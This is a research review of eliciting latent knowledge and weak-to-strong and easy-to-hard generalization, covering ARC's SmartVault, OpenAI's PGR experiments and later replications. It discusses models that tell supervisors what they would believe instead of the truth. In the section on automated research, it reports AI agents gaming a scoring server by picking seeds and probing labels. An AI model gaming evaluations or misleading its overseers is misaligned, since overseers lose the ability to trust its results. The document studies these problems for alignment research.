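# Weak-to-Strong Generalization and the Problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Models

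## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and OpenAI's proposal

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its human supervisors cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the problem in December 2021. Two years later, a team at OpenAI proposed an experimental way to study a similar problem. The team trained large language models on answers written by much smaller ones and found that the larger models were often more accurate than the smaller ones, an effect it called weak-to-strong generalization. Other researchers have trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. It is less clear whether either kind of experiment addresses ARC's worry that a model could learn to give the answers its supervisors would believe. Nobody would notice, because those answers are also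 true on every question the supervisors can check.

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for some purpose. Each example usually comes with a label, the answer the model should give, and training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. For chat assistants, the labels are often people's preferences between replies. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and the developers train the assistant to score well with the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) addresses cases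 where they can't.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has too many moving parts for a person to operate well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it. The AI relies on a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and generates the video that the camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to anticipate their ratings. It then searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

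Many of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One may keep the diamond safe, while another may swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The resulting videos look the same and get the same rating. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find plans that defeat those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather avoid having people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

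The predictor must still represent the tampering in some sense, or it could not predict what a tampered camera would show. The proposal is to attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter truthfully answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

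It is philosophically difficult to say what a model "knows", and Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition. They consider only clear cases, where the question is about something concrete, the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and the predictor got the video right only because its calculations took into account the same fact the reporter denies.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

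Christiano and colleagues' own first strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it answers hard ones honestly. A weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter is fine-tuned on their answers. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible, at first sight, that this would work, because the predictor already understands the scene and putting that understanding into human words may be the most natural way to answer.

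Their counterexample starts from a guess that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which, so observing some of them makes it possible to calculate probabilities for the rest. A person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

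A direct translator converts one into the other. It looks through the points, finds the diamond and reports which of the person's values applies. A human simulator does something else. It takes just the actions and the videos, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer the question whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

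| What happened | Label in the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, plain on the video | No | No | No |
| Theft that the labellers missed | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
| Theft behind a perfectly hacked camera | None | No | Yes |

If the labels are flawless, the training data contain only cases like the top two rows. Both reporters then have the same loss, so which one training finds depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution over others that fit equally well. Once the data include a case like the third row, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistaken label while the translator is penalized for answering correctly. An appendix to the ARC report limits this problem to systematic errors, since a simulator can only copy mistakes that follow some pattern.

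Christiano and colleagues mostly set human error aside, because they think there are decent ways to reduce or tolerate it. One could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is, or train a second AI to point out how the labeller might have made a mistake. If the reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would also be tolerable. They worry more about the tie, because it would remain even with perfect labels.

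One way to break the tie is to favour simpler reporters. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, whereas a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping may grow as the predictor becomes more capable, while the model of the person stays the same size. If the predictor's concepts are far from human ones, the translator could end up more complicated than the simulator, and a preference for simplicity would then select the simulator. Using better-informed labellers has a similar limit. People with AI assistants could label trickier cases correctly, but a reporter could simulate those people instead, and it would still miss a theft that exploits physics none of them understands. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals to solve the problem. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received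 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, and it describes a case that would defeat each main family of proposals.

Training on easy questions might still work in practice. ARC's method is a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and another needs to find only one coherent scenario, however unlikely, in which it fails. ARC uses this strict standard because a technique that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

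The ARC report also describes what optimists seem to believe. Some think ELK will turn out to be easy, perhaps because training on questions people can answer will also produce honest answers to questions they can't. Some think weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise, will help solve the problem before it becomes pressing. OpenAI's plan drew on both hopes.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and set it a four-year goal. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, a model able to do research on aligning other models, and have many copies of it continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence directly. People would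 still have to align that first model themselves, even though the team expected it to exceed them already in some important respects.

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), that December. No superhuman model existed to experiment on, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. The large model trained on the small model's labels nearly always outperformed the small model, though by amounts that varied widely between tasks.

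Burns and colleagues expect that a student model can outdo its teacher because the teacher isn't teaching it anything new. A base model that can write complicated code should, intuitively, also know whether that code does what the user asked for. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the many things the model could report is wanted. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), put the point in ARC's vocabulary: "we just need to elicit their latent knowledge."

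Leike gave an example in a companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Suppose people want a large model to tell them the truth about questions they can't answer. They could train it on questions they can answer, and hope that it learns the concept "truth" from those and applies it to the rest. Some of their answers may be wrong, and the model might have answered more accurately by itself.

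This is nearly ARC's first strategy, except that Leike allows the labels to contain mistakes. By ARC's analysis, the mistakes make the problem worse, because a reporter that copies predictable ones fits the training data better than an honest reporter. Burns and colleagues agree that, with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and so perform no better. They hope the student can still outperform its supervisor because training is short and the truth is easier to learn than the pattern of the supervisor's errors. Whether this holds depends on the models and the errors, so it is worth testing experimentally.

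### How far the two problems coincide

Burns and colleagues call their setup "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". In a footnote, they equate a student's imitation of its weak supervisor with learning ARC's human simulator. So both groups are concerned with the same failure, but they judge methods by very different standards.

ARC asks for a strategy that works however training shapes the model, and a single clear case in which the model knows the truth but answers falsely is enough to refute it. Burns and colleagues instead measure average accuracy on test questions. Suppose a supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, 290 through ignorance and ten because somebody has hacked the camera. A student that corrects the 290 but repeats the ten scores 99 per cent. This would be an excellent weak-to-strong result but a failure for the SmartVault, because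 the purpose of the reporter is to catch cases like those ten.

The two also differ in how they establish what a model knows. Burns and colleagues treat the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels as a rough measure of everything it knows about the task. This is sensible for an experiment, but it requires correct labels, which nobody has in the cases that concern ARC.

Base models are trained to predict human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. The large models in OpenAI's experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that imitation of the supervisor may therefore be a smaller problem in their experiments than it will be for future models. ARC had already raised a version of this worry in 2021, warning that as language models improve, it could become harder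 to tell whether their words express what they have worked out or only predict what a person would say.

### What the plan takes for granted

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues list the assumptions behind their plan and say they do not think these necessarily hold by default. The plan depends mostly on four of them.

OpenAI assumes that base models, even highly intelligent ones, do not deceive, because they have no long-term goals of their own and so no motive to mislead the people fine-tuning them. ARC's worst case includes the possibility that base models do deceive.

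They also assume that the concepts people care about are natural to the model. The model should have some concept, such as honesty, that extends to hard cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. Fine-tuning should also be able to bring that concept out easily. ARC's counterexample challenges this assumption. The honest reporter exists, but the translation it has to perform is so complicated that training finds something else.

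A third assumption is that the elicited concept is robust enough, or does not need to be. If developers turn it into a reward model and train another system to score highly, that system will tend to learn to give answers that the reward model misjudges, much as the SmartVault's search can find plans that fool the camera. A reward model with high average accuracy could still fail, because the search does not sample questions at random. The team had not yet tested this assumption.

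Finally, the plan assumes that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond their supervisors. In a companion post, Leike calls this figure "a rough educated guess" and sketches how one might cover the gap. Weak-to-strong training alone might cover one order of magnitude, the relative ease of judging work rather than producing it might cover one or two more, and other methods of supervision might cover the rest. He placed superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude above human level, outside what these techniques were meant to handle. According to the appendix, the plan also requires progress to be gradual enough to leave time for using such models, but it does not require anyone to settle the hard philosophical questions about human values first.

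Leike was himself uneasy about relying on generalization alone. He wrote that applying the method to questions nobody can check requires a "leap of faith", and that a superhuman model might well recognize when this is happening and exploit it. He preferred to use weak-to-strong training as one of many consistency checks on a model's claims, with enough checks that the model would not be capable of lying convincingly. ARC had also considered consistency checks but was less sure they would keep working as models became more capable. Passing them depends mostly on knowing what people find consistent, so for a sufficiently complicated predictor, giving answers that only seem consistent might be easier than translating its knowledge honestly. ARC did not consider this argument conclusive and left open the possibility that some check might favor honesty.

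In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight", but he still considered aligning models whose actions people cannot understand an unsolved problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published that April by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that do research on weak-to-strong training. On a pair of small models, the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, while the best method tuned by two human researchers closed 23 per cent. However, one of the agents' leading methods brought no significant gain when the team tried it on a production model.

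## Experiments in which weak models label data for strong ones

The figures of 97 and 23 per cent are scores for performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to compare the results of three rounds of training.

### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues split a set of questions with known answers into two halves. They train a small model, the weak supervisor, on the correct answers to the first half, then use it to label the second. For yes-or-no questions, each weak label is the probability the supervisor assigns to yes. A large model trained on these weak labels is called the strong student. Another copy of the large model, trained on correct answers, is called the strong ceiling and indicates how well the student could have done with perfect labels.

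All three models then answer test questions that none of them has trained on, and PGR follows from their accuracies:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student scores below 0 if it performs worse than its supervisor, 0 if it performs equally well, and 1 (100 per cent) if it matches the ceiling.

Most of the experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with roughly ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. In a side experiment on image recognition, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer vision models. Burns and colleagues left the newer models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, which uses the model's internal features to pick a category.

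| Strong model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

With ViT-B/8, the student's accuracy was 7.6 points higher than its supervisor's, out of a possible 18.3, so its PGR is about 41.5 per cent. It was the more accurate of the two students but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies.

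The image experiment was meant to avoid a problem that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Language models pretrain on text that people wrote, some of which probably contains questions and answers much like those in the tests. A student might do well partly because it has already seen human-level answers. A future model won't have seen answers to questions that people can't answer, so its knowledge may be harder to bring out. The two vision models had pretrained only on unlabeled images, using a method called DINO. Students built on these models still beat AlexNet comfortably, so weak-to-strong generalization can happen without leakage. How much leakage adds to the results on language is still unknown.

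### Results with naive fine-tuning

Naive fine-tuning means training the student on the weak labels with only the usual objective. Burns and colleagues tried it on three kinds of task, and the gain was much larger on some than on others.

The first was a collection of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as science, ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50 per cent. Even with very weak supervisors and students many orders of magnitude larger, naive fine-tuning recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR also rose with the size of the student, which is encouraging if the difference in ability between supervisors and models is going to grow.

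In the chess puzzles, the model reads the moves leading up to a position and must produce the best next move. Here the trend was reversed, and for any given supervisor PGR fell as the student grew. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. The base models had seen many games between fairly strong players during pretraining, and training on weak labels apparently made them lose some of the skill they had gained. PGR does not measure this loss, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the base model.

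In the third task, reward modelling, models predicted which of two replies people had preferred, on the data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Students typically recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. This is the most worrying result, and Burns and colleagues took it as evidence that RLHF in its basic form will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They left open why students recovered so much less of the gap here than on the language datasets.

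### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from the confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions, even against the weak labels. For a single yes-or-no question, the student minimizes

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here f is the probability that the student gives to "yes", w is the weak label, and h is the student's own prediction hardened to a flat 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α sets how far the student trusts itself. The two terms are equivalent to one cross-entropy term with a blended target:

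target = (1 − α) · w + α · h

Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student leans towards yes, so h is 1. Burns and colleagues used a weight of 0.75 for their largest students, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training therefore pushes the student towards a fairly confident yes, even though the supervisor leaned towards no.

At this weight, no weak label can move the target to the other side of 0.5. Even a label of 0, meaning a fully confident "no", would leave it at 0.75. The supervisor has the most influence at the start, because α begins at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training. In effect, the student first learns the task from the weak labels, then trains increasingly on its own predictions.

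The danger is that the student grows confident in something false. For example, it could satisfy the second term perfectly by answering yes to everything. Burns and colleagues prevent this by setting the threshold for a hardened yes so that exactly half the questions in each batch pass it. This works because they had balanced their datasets. With other data, one would first have to estimate the proportion of yes answers. They also consider the technique practical only for questions with few possible answers. The threshold doesn't correct a student that answers yes the right number of times but to the wrong questions.

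With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. On many of the datasets the student came close to its ceiling. With smaller students the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning, and it also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a student can recover most of the measured gap and still perform like a model from an earlier generation.

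Burns and colleagues tried several more familiar ways of handling bad labels, but these mostly did not help. Keeping only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident improved results only when the labels were very poor, at around 60 per cent accuracy. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change the student brought no significant gain, and neither did training it to give the same answer when a question was rephrased. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so better versions might work.

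### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

PGR on chess was high when the gap between supervisor and student was small and low when it was large, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in small steps, a method called bootstrapping. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still. They used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. Accuracy on chess kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off with naive fine-tuning.

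Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language datasets and none on reward modelling. A wide gap between the weak and strong models had not hurt PGR on those tasks, so there was little to gain from dividing it into smaller steps. This is a problem for the plan to align a slightly superhuman model and use it to align the next, because shorter steps will not help if reward modelling recovers only a tenth of even a modest gap.

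Generative fine-tuning did help with reward modelling. Before training on weak labels, the student trains on the text of the conversations and replies, as in pretraining. This is meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model. For instance, an earlier language model trained on online reviews had developed a clear internal representation of whether a review was positive. Burns and colleagues included the replies that people had ranked worst, so the text alone should not have revealed which replies people preferred. They acknowledge, though, that some replies came from people or stronger models, and training on them may have given the student a little help.

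Generative fine-tuning raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the gain does not come from giving the student an advantage over the ceiling. Stopping the student's training at the best point brought PGR to 30–40 per cent, but finding that point requires the correct labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a mathematical model to offer one explanation for the benefit. Generative fine-tuning concentrates the strong model on inputs that belong to the task, and how well it does so limits how accurately the model can learn the task's features from weak labels. Burns and colleagues left testing the method outside reward modelling to future work.

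### Would it be enough to ask?

A more basic objection is that these experiments examine a mistake nobody would make. If people had to choose between two actions by a superhuman model and could understand neither, they would choose more or less at random, and they would know it. Surely they would not go on to train the model on those choices. They would instead train it to follow instructions on tasks they could judge, and then tell it in words what they wanted.

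The objection is strongest where labels are close to random, and weaker where supervisors are usually right but can't tell which of their answers are wrong. The experiments are closer to the second case. Following instructions also has to generalize from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't, and a model could instead learn to do whatever looks to people like following the instruction. Still, plain instructions are the natural baseline for weak labels, and Burns and colleagues' own results show that they are a strong one.

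"Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision" compares fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language datasets. In prompting, the model gets no further training and receives the question with an instruction, sometimes followed by five worked examples. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the largest models, which rivalled fine-tuning on many of the tasks when given five correctly answered examples. When the weak supervisor supplied the five answers, the largest models did about as well as naive fine-tuning on weak labels or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting.

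This makes the headline figures less impressive. If GPT-4 can answer many of these questions after five examples, a PGR of 80 per cent on them partly measures how easy the knowledge was to elicit. The chess results support the same conclusion, since some students would have played better without the training.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on prompting. They suspect, but had not tested, that leakage inflates prompting results more than fine-tuning results, because a prompt should work best on tasks that resemble something in the pretraining text. They also argue that prompting encourages a model to continue the text as a person might, while fine-tuning encourages it to output its latent knowledge, however it acquired it. For a superhuman model the difference could be large, because a plausible human continuation would contain a human-level answer.

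The second argument has two weaknesses. Fine-tuning on weak labels rewards agreement with the supervisor, so it can also produce human-level answers through imitation. And a developer who has already trained a model to follow instructions is no longer prompting a pure predictor of human text. The first argument has a little more support from the image experiment, where the strong models could not be prompted, yet weak labels still elicited abilities that had never appeared as answers in the models' training.

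### EleutherAI's replication

OpenAI released code for the experiments and offered $10 million in grants for related research. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, less than a year into the team's four-year plan.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. All the models were nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets. PGR was positive on all of the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's models.

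The improvements replicated less well. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the gains were small and uneven enough that they could be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). OpenAI's curves also show little benefit for models of roughly this size, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this did not consistently help. Using simple classifiers on the student's internal activity to find and remove doubtful labels did not consistently help either.

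EleutherAI suggests that naive fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If that is right, part of the remaining gap may come from new things the ceiling model learned by training on thousands of correct answers, which elicitation could not have produced. PGR can't separate this new learning from latent knowledge, so a score well below 100 per cent might be as good as elicitation gets. EleutherAI also points out that results varied so much between datasets that anyone using weak-to-strong training would need a more reliable source of correct answers to check whether it had worked.

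### Automated attempts to raise the score

By 2026, two members of the original team, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, were at Anthropic, working with Wen and colleagues on the AI agents that reached a PGR of 97 per cent. The task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters supervising a newer one with four billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start. They shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The work took five days and 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, so their PGR of 23 per cent is a baseline for known methods, not a measure of what people could have invented.

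Some of the agents' methods rely very little on the supervisor. One of them, which reached 93 per cent, searches the strong model's internal activity, without using labels, for a direction that seems to separate true answers from false ones. The search doesn't establish which end of the direction is "true", so the agents chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels. The method then gives more weight to training examples where this internal signal and the weak label agree. This is close to the role Burns and colleagues originally described for the supervisor.

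The 97 per cent figure is probably too high, however. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some also cheated by training the same method with many random seeds and keeping the highest-scoring run, or by changing a single answer to see whether the score went up, which reveals the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even honest use of the server gave the agents feedback based on correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

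Results on other data are a fairer test of the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 94 per cent on checking mathematical answers and 47 per cent on checking code, the latter still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 75 per cent on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor code result to the method's heavy dependence on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

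The attempt on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, ran into similar trouble. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 78 per cent in the original experiment. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's preference between the two replies, and trains on the corrected labels. On Sonnet 4 it added half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, by scoring a bare choice between A and B without letting the model reason first.

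## Experiments that train on easy questions and test on hard ones

Methods that train on weak labels have to work despite errors in those labels. The alternative is to leave out the questions that supervisors can't answer. People label only easy questions, which they get right, and hope that the model will also do well on hard ones, an ability called easy-to-hard generalization. This is the same as ARC's first strategy, except that all the labels are correct. The model has no supervisor errors to copy, but ARC's two reporters still fit the labels equally well.

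In the AXRP interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase describes the two designs as different ways of using the same imperfect labeller, who knows most of the easy answers and few of the hard ones. One design trains on all the labeller's guesses, which gives noisy labels, while the other trains only on the answers the labeller is sure of, which gives clean labels on easy questions. The second design assumes that labellers know which questions they can answer. That assumption would fail in the SmartVault if a thief hacked the camera perfectly, because the question of whether there had been a theft would look easy and people would confidently get it wrong.

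### Hase and colleagues' experiments

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models given only easy examples often did almost as well on hard questions as models given hard examples. They worked mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open-weight base model, and checked some results on smaller Llama-2 models, a chat version, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b.

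The experiments used seven measures of hardness. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh reflects how poorly smaller models predict the answer. The measures often differed on which questions were hardest, but Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as hardness rose by almost every measure.

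The team also tried three ways of fitting a model to the examples. The lightest was to put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Another was to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on top of the unchanged model, as in OpenAI's image experiment. The third was QLoRA, which fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added parameters. The main comparisons used 160 examples for the probes and QLoRA.

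To score the results, Hase and colleagues defined the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the examples the model received, and "untrained" means it received none. For example, if a model gets 50 per cent of the hard questions right without examples, 60 per cent after hard examples and 58 per cent after easy ones, its SGR is 8/10, or 80 per cent.

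With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b's SGR was between 70 and 100 per cent on all four question sets:

| Question set | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (mathematics and science) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
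| GSM8k (mathematical word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Only the ARC estimate is precise. The interval for MMLU is very wide and the one for StrategyQA includes zero, partly because the gap to recover was small. For instance, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy on MMLU questions of all levels only from 48 to 57 per cent. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, since SGR on MMLU was also near 100 per cent for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. QLoRA gave similar results on everything except GSM8k, where easy examples worked less well.

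A wider difficulty gap between training and test questions reduced the benefit. When models were tested on college science, SGR was 74 per cent after training on 8th-grade examples. Training on 3rd-grade examples gave an SGR of 57 per cent, still more than half the benefit of training on college questions.

Easy examples can even be the better choice when hard ones are expensive or unreliable. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, and found that a fixed budget usually gave better results when spent on easy questions. They also mislabelled hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones, and on MMLU, easy data gave better results once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since even people with doctorates can get as many as 40 per cent of specialized physics questions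 wrong.

### The choice of baseline

SGR resembles PGR but measures improvement from the untrained strong model's score rather than the weak supervisor's. Hase and colleagues object to PGR's baseline because a strong model may beat its supervisor before any training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supervisor scores 50 per cent. The strong model scores 70 per cent untrained, 72 after training on weak labels and 80 after training on correct ones. PGR is 22/30, or 73 per cent, although the weak labels added only two of a possible ten points.

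In the interview, Hase explains that OpenAI's baseline represents a person attempting the task alone. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to rely on the model or do the work themselves. The untrained model is a better baseline for judging whether the training brought out any knowledge. Against that baseline, the chess students that played worse than the untrained model would have scored below zero.

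### How ten easy questions could help

Ten questions from a 3rd-grade science exam can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model learned the physics in pretraining and that easy examples elicit its knowledge almost regardless of how hard the questions are. For instance, the examples might lead the model to answer from an internal representation of truth that is the same for easy and hard statements.

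The examples may help only by showing the model how to lay out an answer. To test this, Hase and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the same format, such as what colour the sky is. These helped, but the best real examples usually helped more. Hase estimates in the interview that trivial questions account for about half the effect. He thinks the rest comes from cueing the model to the subject, so that it answers as someone doing biology would.

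Part of the effect could also come from the models having seen the test questions in pretraining. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out, and they recommend repeating the experiments with private questions or ones written after pretraining ended.

### Less favourable results on chess

Burns and colleagues had reported similar experiments in an appendix to their 2023 paper. For chess, they used puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how often people of different strengths solve it. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles of every level. The models improved on average, and often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher too. But on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse.

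The amount of training may explain part of the difference from Hase and colleagues' results. Burns and colleagues generally trained on 50,000 puzzles, which is enough to change how a model plays, not just bring out what it knows. They saw the models shift towards doing well on easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones.

Their results on language were more mixed. When they ranked questions by the smallest model that could reliably answer them, adding harder questions to the training set generally raised accuracy, though the largest models often did well when trained only on easy ones. They also trained models on the 30 or 50 per cent of questions that GPT-4 judged easiest. In these preliminary tests, accuracy improved with model size faster than it had with weak labels. However, GPT-4's judgements may have been noisy, so the easy set could have included some hard questions.

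### Training an evaluator on easy problems

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that judges answers might do better on harder problems than a model that writes answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained evaluators to judge solutions to level 1 to 3 problems, including whether each step was correct. The evaluators then scored other models' attempts at problems from all five levels.

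The evaluator worked well for choosing among many attempts. A model with 34 billion parameters scored 52.5 per cent on the whole test when the evaluator weighted the votes of 1,024 solutions, while a plain majority vote of 256 solutions scored at most 46 per cent. The evaluator's advantage was larger on the hard problems. Evaluators trained on introductory programming exercises also helped pick out correct solutions to interview-level ones.

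The evaluators were less useful for providing rewards in further training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with these rewards scored 34.0 per cent, slightly above the 33.0 per cent of the best earlier model, which had learned from all five levels. Nearly all of the improvement came on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent. On hard problems (levels 4 and 5), it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, about three more problems out of roughly 260. With a different training set, the gain on hard problems was 2.7 points. Sun and colleagues therefore give better evidence that an evaluator can recognize good solutions to hard problems than that it can train a model to produce them.

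### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

The most direct challenge to Hase and colleagues comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty from the public results of thousands of language models, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that the following formula fits the results as well as possible:

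P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six question sets into ten levels by difficulty, β. A model whose ability equals a question's β has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. They fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training mostly helped with questions of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest level improved on neighbouring levels, but the benefit faded quickly on the harder half. When the gap between training and test difficulty was wide enough, some models did worse than before training.

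Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. On ARC, they found that training on one difficulty level rarely helped with another. But their experiment differs from Hase and colleagues' in ways that make a small gain more likely. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so there may have been less knowledge left to elicit. They also retrained every parameter of each model and went through the data five times, which is much heavier training than putting ten examples in a prompt.

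The two teams also mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty have almost no relation to how difficult questions are for models. Some of Hase and colleagues' hard questions may therefore have been easy for Llama-2-70b, which would help explain the high SGR. But human difficulty determines which questions people can label, and a question too hard for people may still be easy for a model. ELK is meant to bring out that kind of knowledge.

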